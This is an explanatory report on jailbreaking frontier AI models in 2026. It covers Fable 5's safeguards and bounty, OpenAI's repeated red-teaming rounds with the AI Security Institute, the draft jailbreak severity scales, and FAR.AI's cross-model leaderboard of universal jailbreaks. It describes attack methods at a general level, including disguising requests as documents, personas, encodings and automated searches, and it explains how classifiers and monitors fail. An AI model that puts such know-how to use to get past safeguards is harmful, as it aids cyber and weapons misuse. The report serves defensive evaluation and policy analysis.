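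Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's despite 55% fewer blocks overall. A more accurate classifier would produce this result, but so would a laxer one that nobody had attacked hard enough. Distinguishing these explanations requires attacking both versions with the same effort, and so far the only support for the claim is Anthropic's own statement. Biology blocks fell by about 40%, and blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which still receives blocked cybersecurity requests.

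### New places to send a jailbreak

Before July, a researcher with a narrow cybersecurity jailbreak had no obvious programme to send it to. Anthropic's general bug bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, and Anthropic asks people to report those by email instead. Its model safety bounty covers only biological threats.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a separate HackerOne programme where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model for review. Neither of the posts announcing the programme mentions a reward. Researchers can submit narrow findings, and Anthropic considers Amazon's report to be one. The programme does not cover exposed system prompts, so part of Pliny's post would not have qualified.

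Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to attack a power grid, it promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Constant monitoring shortens the time it takes to notice a report, but staff still have to build and test a fix, and in June the fix also had to satisfy a government.

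Anthropic can't tell from reports alone whether others are using the same technique. It needs customers' recent conversations for that, so with Fable 5 it began requiring 30 days of data retention to research jailbreaks and repair its safeguards. The company acknowledged that this requirement hurt it with customers. By November, it was testing an alternative with companies including Salesforce and Stripe, in which automated monitoring runs on prompts and answers stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention even before they adopt this monitoring. Until they adopt it, Anthropic would have little to study after a jailbreak in their traffic unless its live safeguards had caught it.

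## Government testers and successive repairs at OpenAI

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 dealt with one reported technique. OpenAI has been through several rounds of jailbreak and repair with the same outside testers, the British government's AI Security Institute, so its records give some idea of whether repairs make the next jailbreak harder to find. Most of the evidence is OpenAI's own account, taken from the system cards (safety reports) it publishes with its models, although some of the findings are unflattering.

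### What the testers receive

The institute's testers start with far more information than a criminal would. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its biological safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the safety monitor, a second AI model that decides whether an answer may reach the user. During the tests, OpenAI switched off some safeguards and account enforcement so the testers could attack one part of the system at a time.

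This access makes the search much faster, because a tester who can read the monitor's reasoning knows why it blocked an attempt, while an outside attacker has to guess. The institute's testers therefore probably need fewer hours than an equally skilled outsider, but an outsider can spend months on the task.

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, can browse the web and run code. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice make a biological weapon, but applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the institute began by attacking o3, an earlier model protected by an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of attacks and patches, it found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and promised to give the institute the updated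 system for further tests. The card doesn't report how long any of the seven took to find.

The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the safeguards and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of defence but not all. A failed search for a full bypass is useful evidence if the testers report how long they searched. If FAR.AI's team needed 13 hours on average to find one, and was equally likely to succeed in any hour, it would have had only about a 5% chance of failing for 40 hours. The average for testers with FAR.AI's skill and access was therefore probably longer than 13 hours. FAR.AI also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model as it reasoned and used tools, which could be a single point of failure.

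OpenAI also recruited 16 experienced red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. To test its monitor, OpenAI built a difficult set of examples that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. The new version caught 84% of the harmful examples.

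AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical commentary on the release, points out that this evidence doesn't show how hard it would be to find another vulnerability after OpenAI fixed the ones the testers found.

### GPT-5.5

In 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5 on cyberattacks, and this time OpenAI reported how long the testers took. They needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak that got prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts over many steps.

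The model behind those safeguards was quite capable. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result was evidence about small, poorly protected networks.

OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem in the copy it received. OpenAI's card does not support a report by the news site The Decoder that the problem was in the deployed version. A problem there would matter more, because customers might also have had the wrong configuration.

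OpenAI reports that its final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other red-teaming campaigns. This shows that the safeguards stopped attacks OpenAI already knew about. A new attempt by the institute's team would have shown whether it could find another jailbreak in six more hours.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 more heavily than any earlier release. The family has three models, and Sol is the most capable. For Sol and the mid-sized Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations, like the probes described earlier. When these classifiers detect a likely harmful answer, the system pauses the output until another check is complete.

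OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) appeared on 26 June, when only a small group of partners had access to the model. It describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10% at first and none after OpenAI's repairs.

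Four private red-teaming organisations worked for over a month, starting on 3 June. They could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before the general release.

The card's account of the institute's work is less reassuring. The institute had similar access, along with the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It reported jailbreaks over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system in response, but the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The testers often needed only hours to find a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. The card says that its descriptions of safeguards apply to all three models unless it names one, so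 the finding covers Sol.

By the general release, OpenAI said it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported. This is weaker than its statement about the private teams, and the card does not report that the institute tested the last repairs. In June, OpenAI had promised to reproduce, mitigate and retest reported jailbreaks. The institute expected more red teaming to find similar jailbreaks, and OpenAI said the two would continue testing.

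The finding is serious because it concerns the kind of jailbreak that OpenAI most wants to stop. OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks assumes that a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange will struggle. Anthropic reasons similarly about projects with many steps. A jailbreak that works throughout a long task removes this protection.

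Cyber misuse may also be harder to guard against than biological misuse. On difficult test sets, OpenAI's monitoring system missed 19.4% of the high-risk cyber examples and 5.2% of the biological ones. OpenAI deliberately allows a lot of security work, including debugging and finding vulnerabilities under human direction, which makes harmful requests harder to distinguish from permitted ones.

The documented rounds with the institute compare as follows.

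| Model | Subject | Time to find a universal jailbreak | OpenAI's response | Test of the repaired system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Biology | Not given; seven found over four rounds | Patched all seven | Further testing promised |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cybersecurity | Six hours | Several updates | Institute could not verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cybersecurity | Often hours | Worked to mitigate each reported jailbreak | Each later round found new ones; none reported for the last repairs |

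### Why the next search matters more than the number of fixes

A developer can confirm that it has fixed a reported jailbreak by running the same attack again, but this doesn't show how many other jailbreaks remain. For example, one hypothetical system has 10 universal jailbreaks, and a test team would need 60 hours on average to find any particular one. Another has 1,000, each of which would take 6,000 hours. If the team finds jailbreaks at random, it needs about six hours on average to find its first in either system.

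The developer of each system then fixes seven jailbreaks. The first system has three left, and the team now needs 20 hours on average to find another. The second has 993 left, and the team still needs about six hours. Both developers can truthfully report seven fixes, and only a new search shows which of them has made progress. (Real repairs often block related attacks too, which would lengthen the next search further.)

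A high number of fixes can even be a sign that a system is easy to jailbreak. Suppose an attacker works eight hours a day and the developer closes each jailbreak five days after the attacker finds it. If finding the next one takes six hours, the attacker has a working jailbreak about 87% of the time, and the developer makes about 12 fixes in ten weeks. If it takes 100 hours, the attacker has one about 29% of the time, and the developer makes four fixes in the same period.

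Recording only whether testers succeed doesn't help much, because good testers nearly always do. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, says that his testers have broken every frontier model, although the attacks have become significantly harder. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail score would have rated both models as failures.

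OpenAI's published figures show no such increase in search time for cyberattacks between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The repairs may still have helped, because the test conditions probably differed. OpenAI notes that testers who return for each launch learn how its safeguards work and get better at attacking them. If a second search takes as long as the first, the safeguards may have improved about as fast as the testers did.

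One search also gives a very uncertain estimate of the average time. If the testers are equally likely to succeed in any hour, a six-hour search is compatible with a true average anywhere from under 2 hours to over 200. A reliable comparison would need several searches by teams of similar skill, with the same access and list of requests. The results should include failed searches, as FAR.AI's did, and the number of new people on each team.

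The time testers take to find a jailbreak also doesn't reflect account bans. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI ran two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, which flagged every active red teamer, and staff banned the accounts. An attacker who loses accounts during the search needs longer than the testers did. AI Lab Watch doubts that bans would do much to stop a determined user. Red teamers, like bounty hunters, also have no reason to hide from detection.

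### What OpenAI changed for Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made universal jailbreaks more dangerous. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A jailbreak that takes six hours to find is much worse on such a model than on a weaker one, so keeping the risk constant requires jailbreaks to take longer to find as models become more capable.

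For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had mainly strengthened the classifiers around the model. For Astra, it invested more in training the model itself to resist jailbreaks. It also improved the safeguards' ability to use information from more than one conversation, which should help against an attacker who spreads a task over several conversations.

The sharp rise in Astra's refusals on OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks mostly shows that the model resists attacks written in advance. OpenAI's multi-turn test is closer to a new search, because its automated attackers change their approach in response to the model's answers. It works as an automated version of the time-to-find measure, counting attempts instead of hours.

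On an earlier form of this test, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as robust as GPT-5.5, which fits the institute's experience of breaking both models' safeguards within hours. Astra did better than its predecessors. This is fairly good evidence that its training generalised, because OpenAI had kept the test's attackers out of that training and describes them as quite different from those it trained against. But OpenAI built the attackers and ran the test without the production classifiers, so the test can't show how long a skilled person would need to defeat the whole system, which the institute's rounds measured for earlier models.

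### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI also pays outsiders to find weaknesses, but its main programme for safety problems, the Safety Bug Bounty, doesn't accept jailbreaks. The programme opened in March 2026 and takes other kinds of safety report. Excluding jailbreaks saves staff from reviewing many prompts that don't reproduce or that only make a model swear, but someone outside the company who finds a serious universal jailbreak can't report it there.

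OpenAI runs private campaigns to find jailbreaks related to biological risk. For ChatGPT agent, it chose researchers by invitation and application. They had to complete a "ladder" of several steps with a single jailbreak strategy, much as Anthropic's participants answer a fixed set of questions. A successful report is therefore evidence that the jailbreak is universal, which saves OpenAI much of the work of judging it. The campaign ran on the released product, so it could also catch weaknesses that the tests before launch had missed. OpenAI also lists a biological bounty for GPT-5.5.

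The ladder excludes narrower jailbreaks, which Anthropic's rewards also discourage. Restricting the campaign to selected researchers probably improves the quality of reports, but it loses the variety of a large crowd. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round on GPT-5.6, but neither the public programme nor the biological campaigns would accept one.

Such a jailbreak can still reach OpenAI in other ways. The company's rapid remediation protocol, introduced with ChatGPT agent for biological risks, also takes reports from social media monitoring and from jailbreaks detected in live traffic. For cybersecurity, OpenAI says it has a rapid response team and that outside testing continues after release. But someone already has a jailbreak by the time it appears on social media or in live traffic, while a bounty can lead a tester to report it before anyone has used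 it to do harm.

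## Severity scales for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first

Jailbreak reports arrive faster than a developer can act on them, and a single bounty can bring in more than a hundred, so the order of repairs matters a great deal. Suppose six reports arrive on one day, and the team fixes them one at a time, taking two days for each. Five describe minor jailbreaks, and the sixth describes one that does 100 times as much harm for each day it stays open. If the team fixes the serious jailbreak last, the total harm is 1,230 units, where one unit is the harm from a minor jailbreak left open for a day. If the team fixes it first, the total is 240.

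Ranking jailbreaks by severity also helps a developer decide which ones not to fix. Any fix can block legitimate users, as the July classifier for Claude Fable 5 did, and a trivial jailbreak may not justify that risk.

Most developers already grade the severity of reports, but outsiders can't see how. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that a finding one company puts in its top category might "barely raise an eyebrow" at another. Although Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release, he finds that the developers contest the severity of its findings and decide alone how long a repair may take. Both also think developers have a motive to grade low, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

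The same problem arose between a company and a government when Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded the industry had no consistent way to evaluate and respond to jailbreaks. The company began working on a common measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that this measure concerns what a jailbreak leads to, not whether one is possible.

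### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Anthropic modeled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points.

Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of attack code. The top score is 4, for a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if only some of the answers work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out, because the attacker then has to supply judgement that the model was supposed to provide.

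Breadth measures how many different targets, tasks or kinds of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

Ease of weaponization is how easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack. It concerns skill with language models, while capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak could therefore be very valuable to experienced hackers and still score low on ease because it takes a very skilled prompter to make it work.

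Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A technique gets full points if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. One that takes months of specialist work to find gets 0. SecurityBrief UK describes a middle grade for techniques that a standard red-teaming effort would find.

The total places the jailbreak in one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding points suits such a scale if each point multiplies the expected harm. For example, if each point doubled it, three extra points would mean eight times the harm, whichever axes they came from. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit" and gives no multiplier per point.

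Adding up the axis scores can overrate a jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability. Such a jailbreak adds no harm, but its points for being public and easy to use could still produce a fairly high total. Anthropic therefore stops scoring and labels the finding informational as soon as capability gain is scored 0, a rule that applies to no other axis.

A rater may raise the severity level that the points produce, but never lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising the level. A single output may be alarming enough, for example if it reveals a new and critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The jailbreak may exploit something fundamental that will take a long time to repair, or it may combine with other open findings into something materially worse.

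The rule against lowering a total afterwards partly answers Barton-Cooper and Gleave's worry about low grading, but it doesn't constrain how a company scores each axis. A company that wanted a low rating would only have to argue that the capability gain was zero.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain by imagining that someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell. This flaw in Log4j, a logging library that many Java programs use, became public in December 2021 and allowed attackers to run their own code on other people's servers.

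The model behaves in essentially the same way in all three versions of the company's example. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, so the jailbreak gives an attacker something unavailable elsewhere and is rated severe. The third is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the finding is rated informational.

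The example also shows why Anthropic lets raters raise a finding's severity level. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth even in 2021, which would lower its total. But it would have found a new, critical flaw in software that companies everywhere were running, and a rater could raise the level for that reason alone.

Log4Shell is rated zero today, but an attacker could still use it against a server that nobody has updated. The rating means only that the attacker doesn't need the jailbreak, and that a better classifier on this one model would hardly protect the server.

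Severity ratings need a date because they can go up as well as down. If an old technique still works on a developer's next, stronger model, it may unlock abilities the previous model lacked. At every release, a developer that keeps a list of past jailbreaks for regression tests would have to rescore those that still work.

Another company's decisions can also change the rating. If a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers have better tools, so they gain less from jailbreaking everyone else's models. Lowering the rating is reasonable for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but it makes the rating less suitable as a measure of safety, because several companies with poor safeguards could each cite the others as the reason their own jailbreaks don't matter.

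The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of what to compare against an open question that might benefit from common practice across companies. A February 2026 report from the Forum adds that a cyber capability that is advanced today may later become commonplace defensive practice.

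### The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026 the Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for cybersecurity. Kumari writes in *Explained* that it is meant to rank successful jailbreaks and help organisations decide which to fix first. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum advises against relying on the ratings until then.

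The framework has four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Severity and likelihood add up to a final rating from low to critical.

| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | The Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | Attack ability similar to that of the model without safeguards |
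| Lowest breadth or scope | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it |
| Highest ease of use | The model does most of the work for a user with little prompting skill | A novice starts an automated attack with little effort |
| Hardest to discover | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Heavy spending on computing, privileged access or special infrastructure |
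| Role of capability gain | Zero ends the scoring | Floor and ceiling for the other scores |

The two systems are very similar, and Tom's Hardware suspects that Anthropic contributed to both but has no confirmation. The Forum also measures capability gain against whatever else is available at the time. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps someone flood a website with traffic until it fails. Black-market services already sell such attacks, so the jailbreak would score 0 unless it produced a better attack than those for sale. The Forum still expects the developer to handle a finding that scores 0 through its ordinary policies and the usual security ratings.

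The systems differ most in how they define the highest grade for capability gain. Anthropic bases it on how useful the output would be to an expert. The Forum bases it on how closely the jailbroken model matches the same model without safeguards, which a developer can measure. OpenAI made this comparison with its jailbroken GPT-5.6, which had lost almost none of its ability. But a jailbreak of a weak model could fit the descriptions of both the highest and the lowest grade, because removing every restriction would restore the model's full ability, which might still be no better than a free scanner. Since capability gain caps the rest of the rating, the finding would presumably rate at the bottom, which is the sensible result.

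In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, severity rises with the number of models and vendors that a technique affects, which neither draft counts directly. Anthropic's definition can even give a lower score to a technique that affects more models, because its examples of what attackers already have include "comparable publicly deployed resources". If a rater took that phrase to cover other companies' jailbroken models, a technique that worked on every model would show no gain on any of them.

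### Scoring the Amazon finding

Anthropic says many less capable models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, including the exploit demonstration. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a post on the security practitioner's blog Resilient Cyber, lists Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 among them.

On these facts, the capability gain is 0, so scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0 (informational). The Forum's framework gives the same result because existing models already offered as much capability.

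The other axes would have given very different scores. *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026) reported that the technique was a three-word request, so it took hardly any skill with language models, and anyone could look it up once the article was published. Illustrative scores on the Forum's scale might be 1 for scope, 2 for ease of deployment and 3 for ease of discovery. If a rater gave the finding 1 instead of 0 for capability gain, simple addition would give 7 out of 12. That one point would move the finding from barely worth recording to the middle of the scale, unless the ceiling on the other scores held the total down.

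The finding also shows a gap in Anthropic's discoverability axis, which gives 0 to a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential and full points to one that is very easy to find. Before the press described the technique, when only a few people had seen the report, Amazon's finding arguably fit both descriptions.

### The dispute over its seriousness

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, says Amazon's finding was not a jailbreak. Her view deserves some weight, since repairing code is ordinary defensive work and she has spent years judging vulnerability reports. But she told Lyons that she was the only outside expert to have read the research paper, so the public debate relies mostly on her reading and that of Anthropic, which was defending its own product.

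The government's side is harder to describe, because the directive gave no details of its concern. Resilient Cyber reconstructs the argument as a worry that if someone can jailbreak a leading model into producing offensive cyber capabilities, those capabilities could reach people who threaten national security. On this view, a bypass that helps with cyberattacks is already serious, even if this particular demonstration produced little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave lean the same way, citing the Fable 5 case as an example of the danger from limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields, although they call the jailbreak "alleged".

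Both sides can accept everything Anthropic reports about the other models and still disagree, because they are rating different things. Anthropic's comparison covers what Amazon got out of Fable 5. Someone worried about national security wants to know the most that the technique could get out of Fable 5, perhaps on a codebase with subtler flaws, where weaker models that match the demonstration might fail. Testers could settle much of this by applying the same technique to code containing vulnerabilities that other available models can't find, and seeing whether Fable 5 finds them and writes working exploits.

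Anthropic has accepted that standard in principle, writing that it wouldn't want attackers to have a jailbreak that let Fable 5 reliably find types of vulnerability no other model can identify. Without such results, the evidence supports calling what Amazon demonstrated "minor", but it is much weaker support for calling the whole technique minor.

Officials may also come to measure capability in their own way. Axios reported in July that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for assessing the capabilities of leading models. If a government and a company each relied on their own secret test results, they could apply the same scale in good faith and still assign the same jailbreak different severity levels, and outsiders couldn't check either rating.

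### From a rating to a repair

A rating is useful to a response team only if it changes what the team does that day. The severity half of the Forum's framework could guide how many false alarms a developer should accept to stop a jailbreak, and the likelihood half could guide how soon the developer must act.

If a severe jailbreak is already public, a developer would lower the classifier's blocking threshold or restrict access at once, accept the resulting complaints, and train a more precise filter afterwards. Anthropic has promised something like this for the most severe cases. If only a trusted reporter knows of an equally severe jailbreak, the developer can take a few days to write variants, train the filter, and test it on harmless requests before release. A mild jailbreak that is widely copied can wait for the next routine retraining, and one that is hard to find may only need to be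 added to the regression tests.

The time limit for fixing a jailbreak should also restart when the facts about it change. If a confidential technique appears on a forum, its discoverability rating immediately goes from lowest to highest, while its severity stays the same.

Experience in software security suggests that tying deadlines too closely to a severity score is risky. For years, American federal agencies set their repair deadlines mainly by CVSS severity scores. The blog Resilient Cyber cites research suggesting that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those mandates with a decision method that takes context into account. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, companies that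 rank flaws by this probability can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

Neither jailbreak scale measures whether anyone is using the technique. An AI developer can find this out more easily than a software company can, because the attacks run on its own servers. Once it has a working example, it can search its logs for the technique, at least where customers allow it to keep their conversations. If there is evidence that a suspicious account has used a jailbreak, the developer should fix that jailbreak first, regardless of its total score.

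Ratings can also guide red teaming. The most useful jailbreak to explore may be one with a high capability gain and a low breadth score, since it would become far more dangerous if a small change made it work on other tasks. Testers can try such changes before attackers do and re-rate the jailbreak. They can also test low-rated findings in combination, because Anthropic counts dangerous combinations as a reason to raise a level. A red team that tested jailbreaks in order of total score would spend more time on public attacks, which get extra points for being easy to find, and less on hidden ones.

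### What the drafts leave open

The same jailbreak can do very different damage depending on where the model runs. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with a model that can change a company's live systems on its own. Neither draft has an axis for what the model can access, so each business would have to adjust the rating to its own setup. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most didn't adjust CVSS ratings.

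Both scales cover only cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar work on other catastrophic risks, including biological weapons. Capability gain will be harder to measure there, because nobody can safely check a weapon recipe by following it. In cybersecurity, a tester can run a scanner and a jailbroken model on the same code and compare the results within hours.

The drafts also leave the grading mostly to the companies concerned. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and the blog's author is a founding member of that project. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting an independent expert hear appeals against a developer's rating. A company could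 overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the case would appear in published statistics. They also want developers' repair times published, to show whether highly rated jailbreaks are fixed faster.

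## Sharing jailbreaks between developers, and attacks that work on several models

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks, built from publicly available jailbreak techniques, on four leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It found 448 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All four developers could read about the same techniques, so the gap mostly reflects how much each had done to defend against them.

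### How FAR.AI built and scored the attacks

The team assembled 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, for example by presenting it as part of a document for the model to complete. The other 44 strengthen or disguise such an attack, for instance with a persona, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message. The team rewrote most techniques instead of copying them, because companies tend to block widely shared prompts.

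The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work. The team first tested each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Attacks that succeeded on at least half the requests in a domain moved on to 24 new ones in that domain, and those that succeeded on at least half of these moved on to the domain's full set of 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the full set counted as universal for that domain.

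| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

On Grok, about 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the guided ones. The red teamer's experience mostly made attacks stronger in the domains where random ones already worked. A developer could therefore find most of these weak spots in its own model before release with an automated search that needs few resources.

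FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an even lower cost of $24 for Grok's weakest domain, cybersecurity. All these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost.

If none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations do. The test therefore can't rule out that as many as 300,000 of the 100 million combinations work on either model. The team also left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, which take more resources and work better against strong defences. Testers from the AI Security Institute, who could study GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards closely, found universal jailbreaks in every round.

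The totals for Grok and Gemini may be too low. When people checked a sample of 600 answers, they found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the misses fell evenly across requests, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% mark. But the team did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so some of these jailbreaks may be less useful to an attacker than they look.

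Defences can also be uneven within one company. Guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. xAI seems to have improved its protection against biological misuse but not against chemical weapons or hacking.

### A minimum standard for known attacks

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. A model meets the standard if known or easily discovered versions of the listed techniques can't reliably get usable help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues argue that failing the standard is a sign of poor engineering, because other companies already run defences that stop these attacks. They recommend several independent layers of defence, including monitors that read the model's reasoning and activations.

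The standard is in effect a regression test that the whole industry could share. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI services, which would give lagging companies a commercial reason to catch up. The team also notes that its method could generate millions of attacks for training safeguards.

That last use would weaken the standard as a test. A developer could train on thousands of combinations from the list and pass without becoming much safer against other techniques, as happened with WildTeaming's model and the DAN prompts. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks and defences change, and it keeps operational details out of the public report. It also tests some developers' models before release, as it did with ChatGPT agent, so those companies may have had practice against its methods.

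### Newer models

FAR.AI intends to update the leaderboard with each major release, but the best evidence on Grok's successors comes from F5 Labs, the research arm of the security company F5, which uses a different method. F5 Labs publishes a monthly index on which a higher score means better resistance. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 93.08 and Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25. In August, it placed Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which matches FAR.AI's ranking.

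A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 High third, with a score of 93.31. xAI may have closed much of the gap within a few months. Some of the rise could come from the settings F5 used, because a model that reasons before answering is often harder to jailbreak. The index doesn't count universal jailbreaks for weapons, so it can't show how Grok 4.7 would do on FAR.AI's test.

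iAfrica reported that Google's newest models did best in Gray Swan's prompt injection tests. But a company that defends well against prompt injection can still defend badly against jailbreaks.

### Where a refused user can go

If Fable 5 refuses a person's question, they can ask another model. Attackers also teach one another to jailbreak models. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to an interview with FAR.AI head Adam Gleave, mentions that the terrorist group Boko Haram has trained its cells to jailbreak the models it uses to troubleshoot explosives.

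FAR.AI's researchers also had to find models that would comply. They used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write most of their harmful test requests. They then had other open-weight models rate the requests, because proprietary models frequently refused.

Doubling the cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 hardly affects an attacker who can jailbreak Grok for $58 and use it for the same task. It matters more for tasks that only Fable 5 can do well, such as finding subtle flaws in software. For this reason the Frontier Model Forum's framework rates a jailbreak by what it adds to tools already available, including models with weaker safeguards. A strong developer therefore has some interest in helping weaker competitors, since their failures reduce the benefit of its own safeguards.

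### Why an attack works on one model and fails on another

Attacks often transfer between models because developers build their models in similar ways. Much of the training text comes from the same public sources, and companies teach refusal with similar examples. Models are therefore likely to have gaps in the same places, such as unusual formats that refusal training rarely covers. In FAR.AI's test, some techniques raised the attack success rate on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others helped in some domains and helped little or not at all in others.

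Safeguards around the model differ much more between companies. For example, suppose a disguise gets two models to each answer 60% of harmful requests, but only one model has an output classifier, which catches 95% of harmful answers. The attacker then gets answers to 60% of harmful requests from the unprotected model and 3% from the other. The attack appears not to transfer, even though both models are equally vulnerable to it.

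A developer that receives a jailbreak from another company should test it with the classifiers switched off as well as on. If the jailbreak works only when they are off, the classifiers are the only thing stopping it, and an attacker who finds a way past them can combine that method with the jailbreak.

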